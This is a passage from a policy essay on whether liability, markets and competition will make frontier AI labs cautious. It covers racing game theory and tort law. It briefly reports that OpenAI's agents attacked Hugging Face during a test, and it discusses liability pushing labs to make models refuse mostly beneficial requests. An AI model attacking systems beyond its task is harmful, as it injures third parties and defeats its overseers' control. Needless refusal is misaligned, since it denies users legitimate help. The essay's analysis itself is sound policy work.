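Donald Trump pointed to the threat of government intervention, posting on 14 September, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" CBS News could not tell which powers he meant. Kratsios likewise said the government has enough tools for such problems and has used them before.

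Companies do have some reason to be careful, because ignoring safety can bring government action as well as lawsuits from injured customers. Trump wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had tried to label the company's models a security risk, and that one of its more advanced models had been temporarily banned. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Los Angeles Times.

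But that threat will make a lab more careful only if the lab knows what would provoke it. A company can learn from a published rule which conduct will get it into trouble, but it can't learn that when the decision is left to a president, whose views can change. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Trump said his administration was weighing AI controls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). By late September he was promising never to "stifle" the technology.

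Zuckerberg wrote in his September post that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace and "the ability to take its own actions" to do so, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example was Muse, which Meta held back for several months to work on safety and security. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added, according to The Business Times' *Meta's Zuckerberg weighs in on AI safety; favours evaluators over slowdown*.

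Meta's delay is evidence that a company can hold back a product for months while competitors keep selling theirs. But the account comes from Meta itself, and the product was a consumer agent whose faults would mostly have harmed Meta's own users. The argument that market pressure makes companies careful is most plausible in cases like this, and a lab deciding whether to train a more dangerous model faces a harder choice.

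Zuckerberg also suggested that labs could directly affect the pace of development by committing most of their computing power to serving users rather than to "racing towards recursive self-improvement". He said Meta had made this commitment and others could too. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said alignment could become "the gating factor for scaling", according to Asianet Newsable. In other words, Meta might build larger models only as fast as it learned to control them.

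Zuckerberg worries most about concentration of power. In an August essay, he argued that wide access to AI creates checks and balances, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports. In his view, if one person's AI can break into computer systems, everyone else should have an AI that can strengthen their own systems. On this view, an outside regulator could make the danger worse by restricting the strongest models to fewer people.

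Praise for restraint fits awkwardly with Zuckerberg's view that it is "quite dangerous" for labs to train more advanced models and then not release them, since a lab worried about a new model might do exactly that. He could consistently ask such a lab not to train the model at all, because then nobody would have it. His essay also warned that any policy delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign rivals. Meta's own delay lasted several months, so he has to distinguish a company choosing to wait from a government making every company wait.

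Huang, whose company sells chips to AI developers, agrees that the market will hold labs accountable. At a conference in September, he called safety an engineering matter rather than a legal one and said companies should not release a product unless they are confident it is safe.

Founders and investors at a crowded event during San Francisco's Tech Week in October welcomed self-policing for a simpler reason. The Los Angeles Times reports that they said the government's hands-off approach would bring higher profits to companies building AI for defence and security. Some of those products may well make AI safer to use, and demand for them would fit Sacks's account of the market. But an expectation of higher profits under light rules is not evidence that such rules make companies careful.

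### What the lab knows and officials don't

Supporters of self-restraint can also argue that companies see things in their labs that outsiders don't. Sacks wrote to Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab," before saying he would support a decision to slow down. He did not develop the point, but it can be a strong argument.

A lab's staff have watched a model through training. They know where it failed, what it did when a test went wrong and which safeguards they have already tried. An official would learn only some of this, later and probably from a written report, and engineers might have changed the model by the time she finished reading. She might then block a harmless model and delay its benefits, or approve a dangerous one and give the public false confidence. If the people who know most also have reason to be careful, they should make the decision.

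The 2024 "right to warn" letter started from the same fact but concluded that the companies should not be the only judges. A company that knows about a danger is better able to avoid it, but also better able to hide it if disclosing it would cost money. Its knowledge is therefore a reason to trust it only if it also has a motive to be careful.

If people inside the labs are the best judges of their models, their warnings deserve more weight than the opinion of an adviser who hasn't seen what they have. Sacks also can't easily defer to them on whether to slow down while dismissing their public alarm as a panic.

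A lab can have an outside check and still make its own decisions. An auditor with access to test results and staff could learn much of what the lab knows and report whether its safeguards work, while the lab's engineers would decide how to fix any problems. Some opponents of a slowdown accept this kind of check.

### The rules its supporters accept

Sacks is among them. According to 凤凰网, he said the United States should set certain transparency and audit standards, as long as the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies. He accuses METR of lacking that independence. His condition is hard to meet without some outside authority, because a lab that chooses and pays its auditor can't settle whether the auditor is independent. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, told the Associated Press that even outside evaluators may face undue pressure if a lab hires them.

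Zuckerberg calls the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wants more of them and a wider variety. He has also said Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. But he presents these as things a good company does, whereas Sacks was talking about national standards.

Kratsios accepts prior approval in some industries. In January he said that developers of AI medical diagnostics should remain under the Food and Drug Administration and drone makers under the Federal Aviation Administration, according to IAPP. He also saw a strong role for NIST, the government's standards institute, in defining trustworthy AI. But a general-purpose model does not belong to any one of these sectors. The drug regulator can examine a diagnostic tool built on the model, but it is unclear who would examine the model itself for its ability to hack a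 bank.

The White House accord of 29 September starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each signatory is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent outside auditor and report to an independent committee of its board. The accord also leaves room for law, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

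The best-known defenders of self-restraint mostly accept rules that reveal what a lab is doing, but they resist rules that would let an official stop a model or set the pace for everyone.

### What the argument has to show

Self-interest holds a lab back only if the lab expects to lose more than it gains by going ahead. Its expected loss is the chance of harm multiplied by the part of the cost that the lab itself would bear, through damages, lost customers or a lower share price.

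Suppose a lab would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model now instead of spending three months on better safeguards, but releasing it now adds a 1% chance of a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm to everyone is $1 billion, so the lab ought to wait. If it could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, though, its own expected loss would be $200 million, and it would make more money by releasing now. If the attack would also cost it $40 billion in future business, its expected loss would rise to $600 million, and it would make more money by waiting. Sacks could therefore be right even if courts make a lab pay for only part of the damage, provided the lab would also lose enough business and investment.

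The result also depends on the lab's estimate of the risk. If the true chance were 1% but the lab believed it was 0.1%, it would expect to lose $60 million and would release the model in good faith.

Sacks's post mentions only a damaging cyberattack, but the July signatories were worried about AI advancing beyond anyone's ability to control it. For the argument to address the harms employees fear, a company's calculation has to favour caution about those harms too. A lab cannot lose more than everything it has, so a disaster whose damage was a thousand times the lab's value would cost it no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it. Executives who believe that AI could kill everyone have a further motive for caution, since they and their families would die too. That motive doesn't depend on the courts, but it affects only people who take the danger seriously.

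The incentives also have to work before a model reaches the market, when customers cannot yet reject it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and customers could react only once the attack became public.

Finally, the argument requires caution to be in the interest of every lab near the frontier. A lab in third or fourth place has fewer customers to lose and more to gain from catching up, so it may accept risks the leaders would refuse. Sacks answers that OpenAI and Anthropic are far enough ahead that their choices are decisive. That holds only as long as the other labs would still be behind if both slowed down.

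## The case that competition defeats self-restraint

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why such an agreement is so hard.

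Sacks would still tell AI labs to slow down, since nobody is stopping them. Supporters of outside rules answer that a lab that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage and does little to make the world safer, so it may carry on even if its leaders sincerely wish everyone would stop.

### What a lab loses by waiting

Suppose a lab finishes a model but spends six months on extra safety work, while a rival releases an equally capable one. Some customers switch to the rival and may not return once they have rebuilt their software around its model. Researchers who want to work with the strongest systems start to leave. Investors prefer to fund data centres for whichever lab is ahead. Officials tend to seek advice on AI from the lab with the most widely used model, so the cautious lab also loses influence over any future rules. All of these losses make its next model harder to build.

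If a cautious lab holds back a model that would help criminals break into hospitals, but a rival releases one that helps them too, the danger barely changes. A lab that expects this may decide not to wait, even though it would prefer that both labs waited. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but each believes it is in its own interest not to.

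The argument depends on a large advantage to being first, which may not exist. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out that a late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some studies find this is often the better position. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first company gains at least a moderate advantage.

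### Two labs and one decision

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose labs A and B must each decide whether to hold back or proceed with a risky model. If both hold back, each gets 8. If one proceeds alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both proceed, they split the market and get 5 each. Any lab that proceeds must also subtract L, its own expected loss from any harm that follows.

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
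|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 − L |
| **A proceeds** | A gets 10 − L, B gets 2 | A gets 5 − L, B gets 5 − L |

When L is 1 and B waits, A gets 8 by waiting and 9 by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 2 by waiting and 4 by proceeding. A does better by proceeding in both cases, and so does B, so both proceed and get 4 each, although they would have gotten 8 each if both had waited. The labs face this kind of prisoner's dilemma whenever L is below 2.

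Now let L be 2.5. If B proceeds, A still prefers to proceed, because 2.5 is more than 2. But if B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, because 8 is more than 7.5. Each lab will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, which makes this an assurance problem. The labs face this problem whenever L is between 2 and 3.

If L is above 3, a lab waits whatever its rival does. When L is 4, for example, lab A's payoff from waiting is 8 rather than 6 if B waits, and 2 rather than 1 if B proceeds.

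The numbers are illustrative, and other payoffs would move the boundaries. In this model, the two positions disagree about the size of L. Sacks thinks lawsuits and lost customers make L large enough for labs to be careful on their own. Supporters of outside rules think L is too small, or that it falls in the middle range and the labs don't trust each other enough to be careful.

The example also shows how much trust they would need. If A thinks there is a probability p that B will hold back, A expects 8p + 2(1 − p) from waiting and 10p + 5(1 − p) − L from proceeding. Waiting is better when p is greater than 3 − L. A must therefore be more than 90% confident in B when L is 2.1, but only more than 10% confident when L is 2.9. A modest increase in liability could greatly reduce the trust A needs, even if it doesn't make waiting the better choice regardless of what rivals do.

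Askell and colleagues make the same comparison with letters instead of numbers, and derive five factors that make cooperation more likely: trust, a bigger reward when both labs cooperate (the 8), a smaller loss for a lab that cooperates alone (the 2), a smaller gain from exploiting a cautious rival (10 − L), and a worse result when neither cooperates (5 − L).

They also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from being first, don't compete by cutting back on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and the market make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. In the example's terms, the drug industry has a high L. Sacks can cite the role of liability and market pressure, while his opponents can cite the role of regulation.

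L covers only the losses that a lab can avoid by holding back, such as a lawsuit over its own model. It excludes a catastrophe that the rival's model would cause anyway. Suppose that a catastrophe costs each lab 4 in expectation, whether one lab proceeds or both do. If B holds back, A gets 8 by holding back and 6 by proceeding, so it holds back. If B proceeds, A gets −2 by holding back and 1 by proceeding, so it proceeds. Raising the cost from 4 to 40 doesn't change either choice. An executive who fears that AI will kill everyone has a strong reason to stop if her rivals will stop too, but may see little reason to stop alone.

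That conclusion depends on the second lab adding nothing to the danger. If each lab that proceeds adds its own harm of 4, everyone loses 8 when both race, and A gets −3 by joining the race but −2 by staying out. A lab can have reason to stop alone if it thinks its own work makes catastrophe more likely even when a rival is already racing.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. Its model assumes that only the winner's AI matters and assigns a value of zero to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance problem once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Fear of losing to a rival doesn't affect the threshold, because it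 depends on what a lab would do if its rival had already stopped.

That fear affects how much trust a lab needs. If a lab that waits alone in the two-lab example gets 0 instead of 2, the labs still face an assurance problem when L is 2.5, but A must be 83% confident that B will wait, instead of 50%. One commenter on the post adds that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see a very large personal reward in building it soon, which would raise the confidence required.

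### A race with a finish line

The two-lab example treats caution as a yes-or-no choice, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how careful to be. Each team draws a skill level at random and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score for skill minus safety builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

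Teams value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How they value a rival's success depends on their enmity. At an enmity of 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when skill and safety vary over the same range, so that cutting corners can make up for a large lack of skill.

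| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely because each team then has less chance of winning. A team's corner-cutting can harm it only if it wins, so a team that expects to lose risks less by being reckless. Less enmity between teams makes a disaster less likely because a team that can accept a rival's success has less reason to take risks to prevent it.

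More surprisingly, the danger is greater when every team knows everyone's skill. The leader can then see how close the runner-up is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a skill advantage of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. If nobody knows who is ahead, no team can tell that it is in a close race.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer if teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. The effect can be small. At an enmity of 0.5, with skill varying over four times the range of safety, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to about 4.0% with five.

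These results depend on the assumptions that the race ends when somebody builds the first powerful AI, and that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others. But frontier labs release several models a year, watch each other closely and can change their plans. The race model fits best if one of those releases would give its developer a lead that nobody could close.

### Races in which labs can respond

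*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can react to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses its speed, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily in the background. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow with how far ahead it is.

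The results fall into three ranges of risk, much like those for L. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. In the middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. When the risk is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing down at least briefly.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range. A leader that slows down until a determined rival catches up, and then races again, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a profit-maximising firm would still race. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader could afford to slow down.

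If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leading lab keeps racing even when it expects its rival to cooperate, because safety research would take too long to catch up and the disaster could happen in the meantime. If labs plan to cooperate only once the danger is obvious, neither may want to by then.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons why labs go too fast. A lab considers only the share of the danger it adds that falls on itself, and it wants to reach the commercial prize before its rivals. The paper models three labs from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, then removes each reason in turn.

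| What governs the labs' speed | Share of computing power spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| They race for the prize, and each counts a third of the danger it adds | 50% | 75% |
| They race for the prize, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Arriving first brings no advantage, but each counts a third of the danger it adds | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

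In this model, making each lab count all the danger it adds, roughly as perfect liability would, cuts the risk by more than half. That result supports Sacks's side. But the race still ends in catastrophe a third of the time, because each lab still gains by getting ahead of the others. Each side's preferred remedy reduces the risk, but the common rule reduces it more.

Gan calls the calibration illustrative, so the percentages are not forecasts. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that chance is 25% instead, the contest's share of the extra risk from racing falls from 65% to about 44%, averaged over the order in which he removes the two causes. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so, which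 builds a powerful contest into the model. The model leaves out revenue from customers during the race, so it cannot be used to test whether customers would punish a careless lab.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In their model, when the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there.

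Most of these models don't let a worried lab put more effort into safety research without slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh's model fixes the rate of safety progress. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two identical players, also fixes the rate of safety learning and lists this as a limitation. Gan tests a version in which every lab must raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond to the extra safety by racing faster.

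### What "just stop" can tell us

A failure to slow down doesn't prove that the labs are seeking regulatory capture, though Sacks would treat it as proof. Suppose L is 1 and lab A's leaders are sincerely worried. They would much prefer that both labs wait, but they keep training because stopping alone would leave them with 2 instead of 4. Lab B's leaders are cynics who want a licensing rule that start-ups can't afford to meet, and they also keep training because it benefits them. From outside, the labs look the same because both warn about the danger, ask for rules and keep training.

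Regulatory capture and a collective action problem would both lead us to expect a lab not to stop, so its failure to stop cannot show which is the cause. Someone who thought capture was 70% likely before watching the labs carry on should still think it about 70% likely afterwards.

Sacks's test also leaves out one possible explanation for labs failing to slow down despite a serious danger. He argues that liability and customers already make caution good business, but he may be wrong about this, and L may be too small.

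The kind of rule a lab asks for is better evidence of whether it is sincere. A sincere lab should accept a limit that costs it money and binds it as tightly as its rivals, while a lab seeking regulatory capture would prefer heavy paperwork that only large companies can handle, or official approval that protects it from lawsuits. How a lab acts when caution would barely slow it down is also evidence. For example, letting outsiders check its safety tests would set a lab back far less than stopping a training run, so a lab that refuses such checks can't easily blame competition.

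A lab's leaders may also have mixed motives, fearing the technology while welcoming a rule that would hurt smaller competitors. The race models make these motives harder to tell apart. In most of their cases, fewer competitors means less danger, so a worried economist and a greedy incumbent could both favor a rule that drove small labs out of the market.

"Just stop" is a stronger challenge to a lab with a long lead. Such a lab can't claim that restraint would achieve nothing, because rivals can't do the same thing until they catch up. A lab that is nine months ahead could hold back a dangerous capability for most of that time, giving hospitals and banks months to prepare, though it would give up some or all of its lead.

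The models suggest that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the cautious pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. They may even speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is modest compared with what they would have without it. A voluntary promise by all the labs to keep to the cautious pace would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it.

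### When rivals deal with each other repeatedly

The strongest reply to this pessimism is that the labs deal with each other repeatedly. There are only a few leaders, they release models several times a year, and each can see what the others release. Askell and colleagues accept that collective action problems are generally easier to solve under these conditions, since a company has reason to build trust early and avoid retaliation later. They warn that examples in which each party chooses only once tend to make people too pessimistic.

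In the two-lab example, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, but two selfish labs can cooperate if the rounds repeat. With L at 1, suppose the labs face the same choice every few months and have an understanding that both will hold back. If A breaks it, A gets 9 instead of 8 that time, a gain of 1. B then stops holding back, and A gets 4 instead of 8 in every later round, a loss of 4 each time. A comes out ahead by cheating only if it values each round at less than a fifth of the one before, which would be extraordinarily impatient.

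*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to the prisoner's dilemma. Racing makes it more likely that an opponent will race too, so a player that treats the opponent's choice as fixed will overestimate what it gains by speeding up.

Cooperation of this kind depends on each lab noticing when the other cheats. Releases are visible, but a lab can train and use a model internally for months without telling anyone. If B needs four rounds to notice, A collects the extra 1 four times before B responds. A lab then gains by cheating if it values each round less than about two-thirds as much as the round before. A lab that expects the race to be over within a year or two could well be that impatient.

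Fudenberg and Koh add hidden models to their own analysis and get a similar result. If safety research advances at half the labs' top speed, a lab that secretly races for six months gains a lead of three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if the hidden period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it.

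This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models are about different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are before making a single choice, so they can use this only to judge how hard they must compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. A lab may hurry if it learns that its rival is just behind, but it may also pause if it can see that its rival has paused.

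Firms may keep racing even when they can observe each other clearly. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, where a firm that stops cannot start again, each firm suspects that its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low, both firms always race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Early stopping becomes possible again only when detection is very fast.

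Labs may also disagree about what counts as cheating. Askell and colleagues note that real cooperation comes in degrees and that a company can break an understanding without meaning to. If two labs agree to "slow down" and one then uses its current model to make its engineers twice as productive, the other might reasonably call that cheating while the first sincerely denies it.

The biggest threat to repeated cooperation is that the repetition might end. Askell and colleagues warn that if AI advances extremely quickly, responsible development may become more like a one-shot game, because companies would have little time to punish or reward their rivals' behavior. That was speculation in 2019, but by 2026 the labs were reporting that AI did a growing share of their research. If one more round could put a lab permanently ahead, a rival's threat to retaliate later would do little to deter it.

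### How close the followers are

The models support Sacks's point that a long lead makes caution easier. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's skill is known, the winner chooses total safety if its lead is large enough. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close together, because each then gains more by taking advantage of the other's caution.

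Sacks describes the market as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, cooperation has a better chance than if Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are also in contention. In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs racing, 75% with three and 81% with four. A third lab adds much more risk than a fourth, mainly because three labs already race so hard that a fourth soon pushes them to the limit of their computing power.

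American labs cannot easily bring China, which Sacks put six to nine months behind, into a private understanding. Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much that lead matters. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize by about 2.5 against any one rival. At the same rate, a six-month lead over a single rival would give the leader about a 61% chance of winning, and using three of those months for safety work would reduce it to about 56%. Losing five percentage points matters when the prize is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the leader would still be favored to win. Using all six months would make the race even. Gan fitted the rate to an assumed race, so it can only suggest roughly how the trade-off works.

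Followers may also behave worse than leaders. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Executives answer to shareholders and lawyers in a way that players of a game do not, but the result fits the worry that labs in third or fourth place will be less careful. A cautious leader that lets such a lab catch up may then have a close rival that cares less about safety.

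Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make it easier for other labs to follow the leaders. A lab that couldn't have trained such a model itself can start from one and improve it, and a company that later pauses can't recall the copies. This weakens the argument that two leading companies can set the pace for everyone, since some of their followers don't need to match their spending.

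Openness could in theory slow labs down instead. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable as soon as it learns it. In that case, no lab can get ahead, so none has a reason to race, and they slow to the pace that a common rule would have set. Publishing a finished model's weights reveals much less, because the lab can keep its methods secret and work on the next model in private. Gan notes that real releases also arrive late, which preserves a head start, and that foreign rivals can read them.

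## How far liability, customers and investors hold companies back

Sacks's argument holds only if L, a lab's own expected loss from the harm it causes, is large. Pressure from courts, customers and investors works well against some harms and hardly at all against others.

### What liability makes a lab pay

Economists treat liability as one of the costs a company weighs before it acts. Suppose a lab spends x on care, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that causes H of harm. The total cost to society is x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. To minimize it, the lab should keep spending until an extra dollar of care prevents only a dollar of expected harm. A lab that must pay for all the harm will choose this amount, because its own costs are also x + p(x)H. If it expects to pay for only half, its costs are x + p(x)H/2, and it will spend too little on care.

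Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A careful lab would pay nothing under negligence for accidents that happened despite its care, so it has less reason to ask whether it should train a risky model at all.

Liability gives a company too little reason to take care when it couldn't pay for all the damage it might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the Harvard economist Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person takes no more care than if the harm were $30,000, because they would lose everything either way.

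The same thing can happen to a very large company. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion, and waiting would remove a 1% chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $100 billion. The lab can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. If waiting costs $30 billion, the lab makes more money by proceeding, although society would be $70 billion better off if it waited. At that cost, waiting benefits society if the chance of disaster is above 0.3%, but it benefits the lab only if the chance is above 3%.

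Now suppose there is a 1% chance of $50 billion in harm. The lab could pay all of it and stay in business, so its expected loss is $500 million, the same as society's. It will wait if waiting costs $300 million but proceed if waiting costs $30 billion. Proceeding may be the right decision in that case, because avoiding a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage isn't worth $30 billion. Full liability makes a company cautious only when caution costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

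Competition can make a lab too hasty even if it would have to pay for all the harm it causes, because waiting may cost the lab more than it costs society. Suppose waiting would cost the lab $2 billion, but $1.8 billion of that is profit that would go to a rival with a safer model. Society would lose only $200 million from the delay and avoid $500 million in expected harm, so the lab should wait. But the lab would be giving up $2 billion to save $500 million, so it goes ahead.

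Liability can also make a lab too cautious. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, describes a user who asks a model for code that could do harm but probably won't. Under strict liability, the lab would pay if the user misused the code but would capture only part of the benefit if he used it well. The lab might therefore make the model refuse, even though most people who ask would use the code for something valuable. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it lets a court consider the benefits.

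He also thinks negligence works better when a disaster would bankrupt the lab. In one of his examples, a lab with $5 billion in assets chooses how much to spend on preventing a $200 billion disaster. His figures give these costs under strict liability:

| Spending on safety | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Lab's expected loss | Lab's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
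| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off if the lab spent $200 million, but the lab does best by spending $10 million. A negligence rule can improve on this. If a court would accept the $50 million programme as reasonable care, a lab that adopted it would owe nothing after a disaster. Its total cost would be $50 million rather than $60 million, so it would adopt the programme.

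Ramakrishnan says negligence liability also gives the lab a significant incentive to adopt the $200 million programme. But by his numbers that incentive is worth at most $60 million, so a lab that cared only about money would still spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. Negligence liability therefore reduces the judgment-proof problem but doesn't remove it.

### What victims have to prove

These sums depend on a court making the lab pay, which is far from certain. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, so it is unclear when product liability applies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product. A California court had held that social media platforms were not, though it let negligence claims against them proceed. According to Ramakrishnan, Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia*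 and four related cases, which leaves the question to other courts.

Even if AI models are products, product liability applies only when a company sells or distributes them. It wouldn't cover harm done by a model a lab was testing or using internally, or by one stolen from its servers. These are some of the cases that worry safety researchers most. Negligence can apply to all of them, so Sacks's argument would be stronger if it relied on negligence rather than product liability.

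Under negligence law, a victim has to show that the lab was careless, which is hard when few outsiders understand how labs train and test their models. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent experts used to work at the labs, and may still own shares in them or depend on them for access. He wants courts to let juries infer carelessness from some kinds of model behaviour alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide.

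The victim must also show that the lab's carelessness caused the harm. If a lab skipped a safety test, for instance, she may need to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the lab would then have fixed it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks this will defeat many claims. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement when a company was clearly careless and its carelessness made that kind of accident more likely.

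Misuse cases are even harder for victims to win, because a criminal directly caused the harm. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods, such as guns, strictly liable for what their buyers do. The hospital in the earlier example would have to show that the lab was careless and that the attacker used that lab's model. There may be a record if the attacker used the lab's own service, but there may be none if he ran an open-weight model on his own computer. A lab could therefore reduce its legal risk by releasing a model's weights, even though that is more dangerous.

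American negligence law usually compensates people for physical injury and property damage, but it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan thinks that if a lab's AI sales agent defrauds a customer because the lab trained it carelessly, the customer may have no claim against anyone under current negligence law.

Lawsuits can also take years to decide, while a lab releases several models a year. A lab that expects a ruling to bankrupt it may become more reckless in the meantime, because it has little to lose by rushing out a model that could earn enough to save it.

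Perhaps the most worrying problem is that liability can discourage a lab from looking for dangers. If a lab tests a model, finds a risk and releases the model anyway, a victim can use the test results to help prove that the lab knew about the risk. A court may then award punitive damages on top of compensation. It is harder to prove that a lab knew about a risk it never tested for, though a jury might consider the lab careless for not testing.

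Lawsuits can also make information public. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch a model before Google. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. The public learned of the allegation because the family had reason to investigate.

The European Union has settled some of these questions in favour of victims. From 9 December 2026 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume either the defect or the cause if it is likely but too technically complex to prove.

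The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, and only individuals can claim. A patient injured because an attack shut down a hospital's computers might have a case, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover its own losses. The directive will make it easier to sue over a defective chatbot that injures its user, but it leaves many of the costs of a large cyberattack to other laws.

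### The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

Lina Khan wrote in September that large AI companies bear product liability for their models, according to 凤凰网. If she is right, victims can sue without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. Within weeks, two lawsuits were testing how far existing law reaches.

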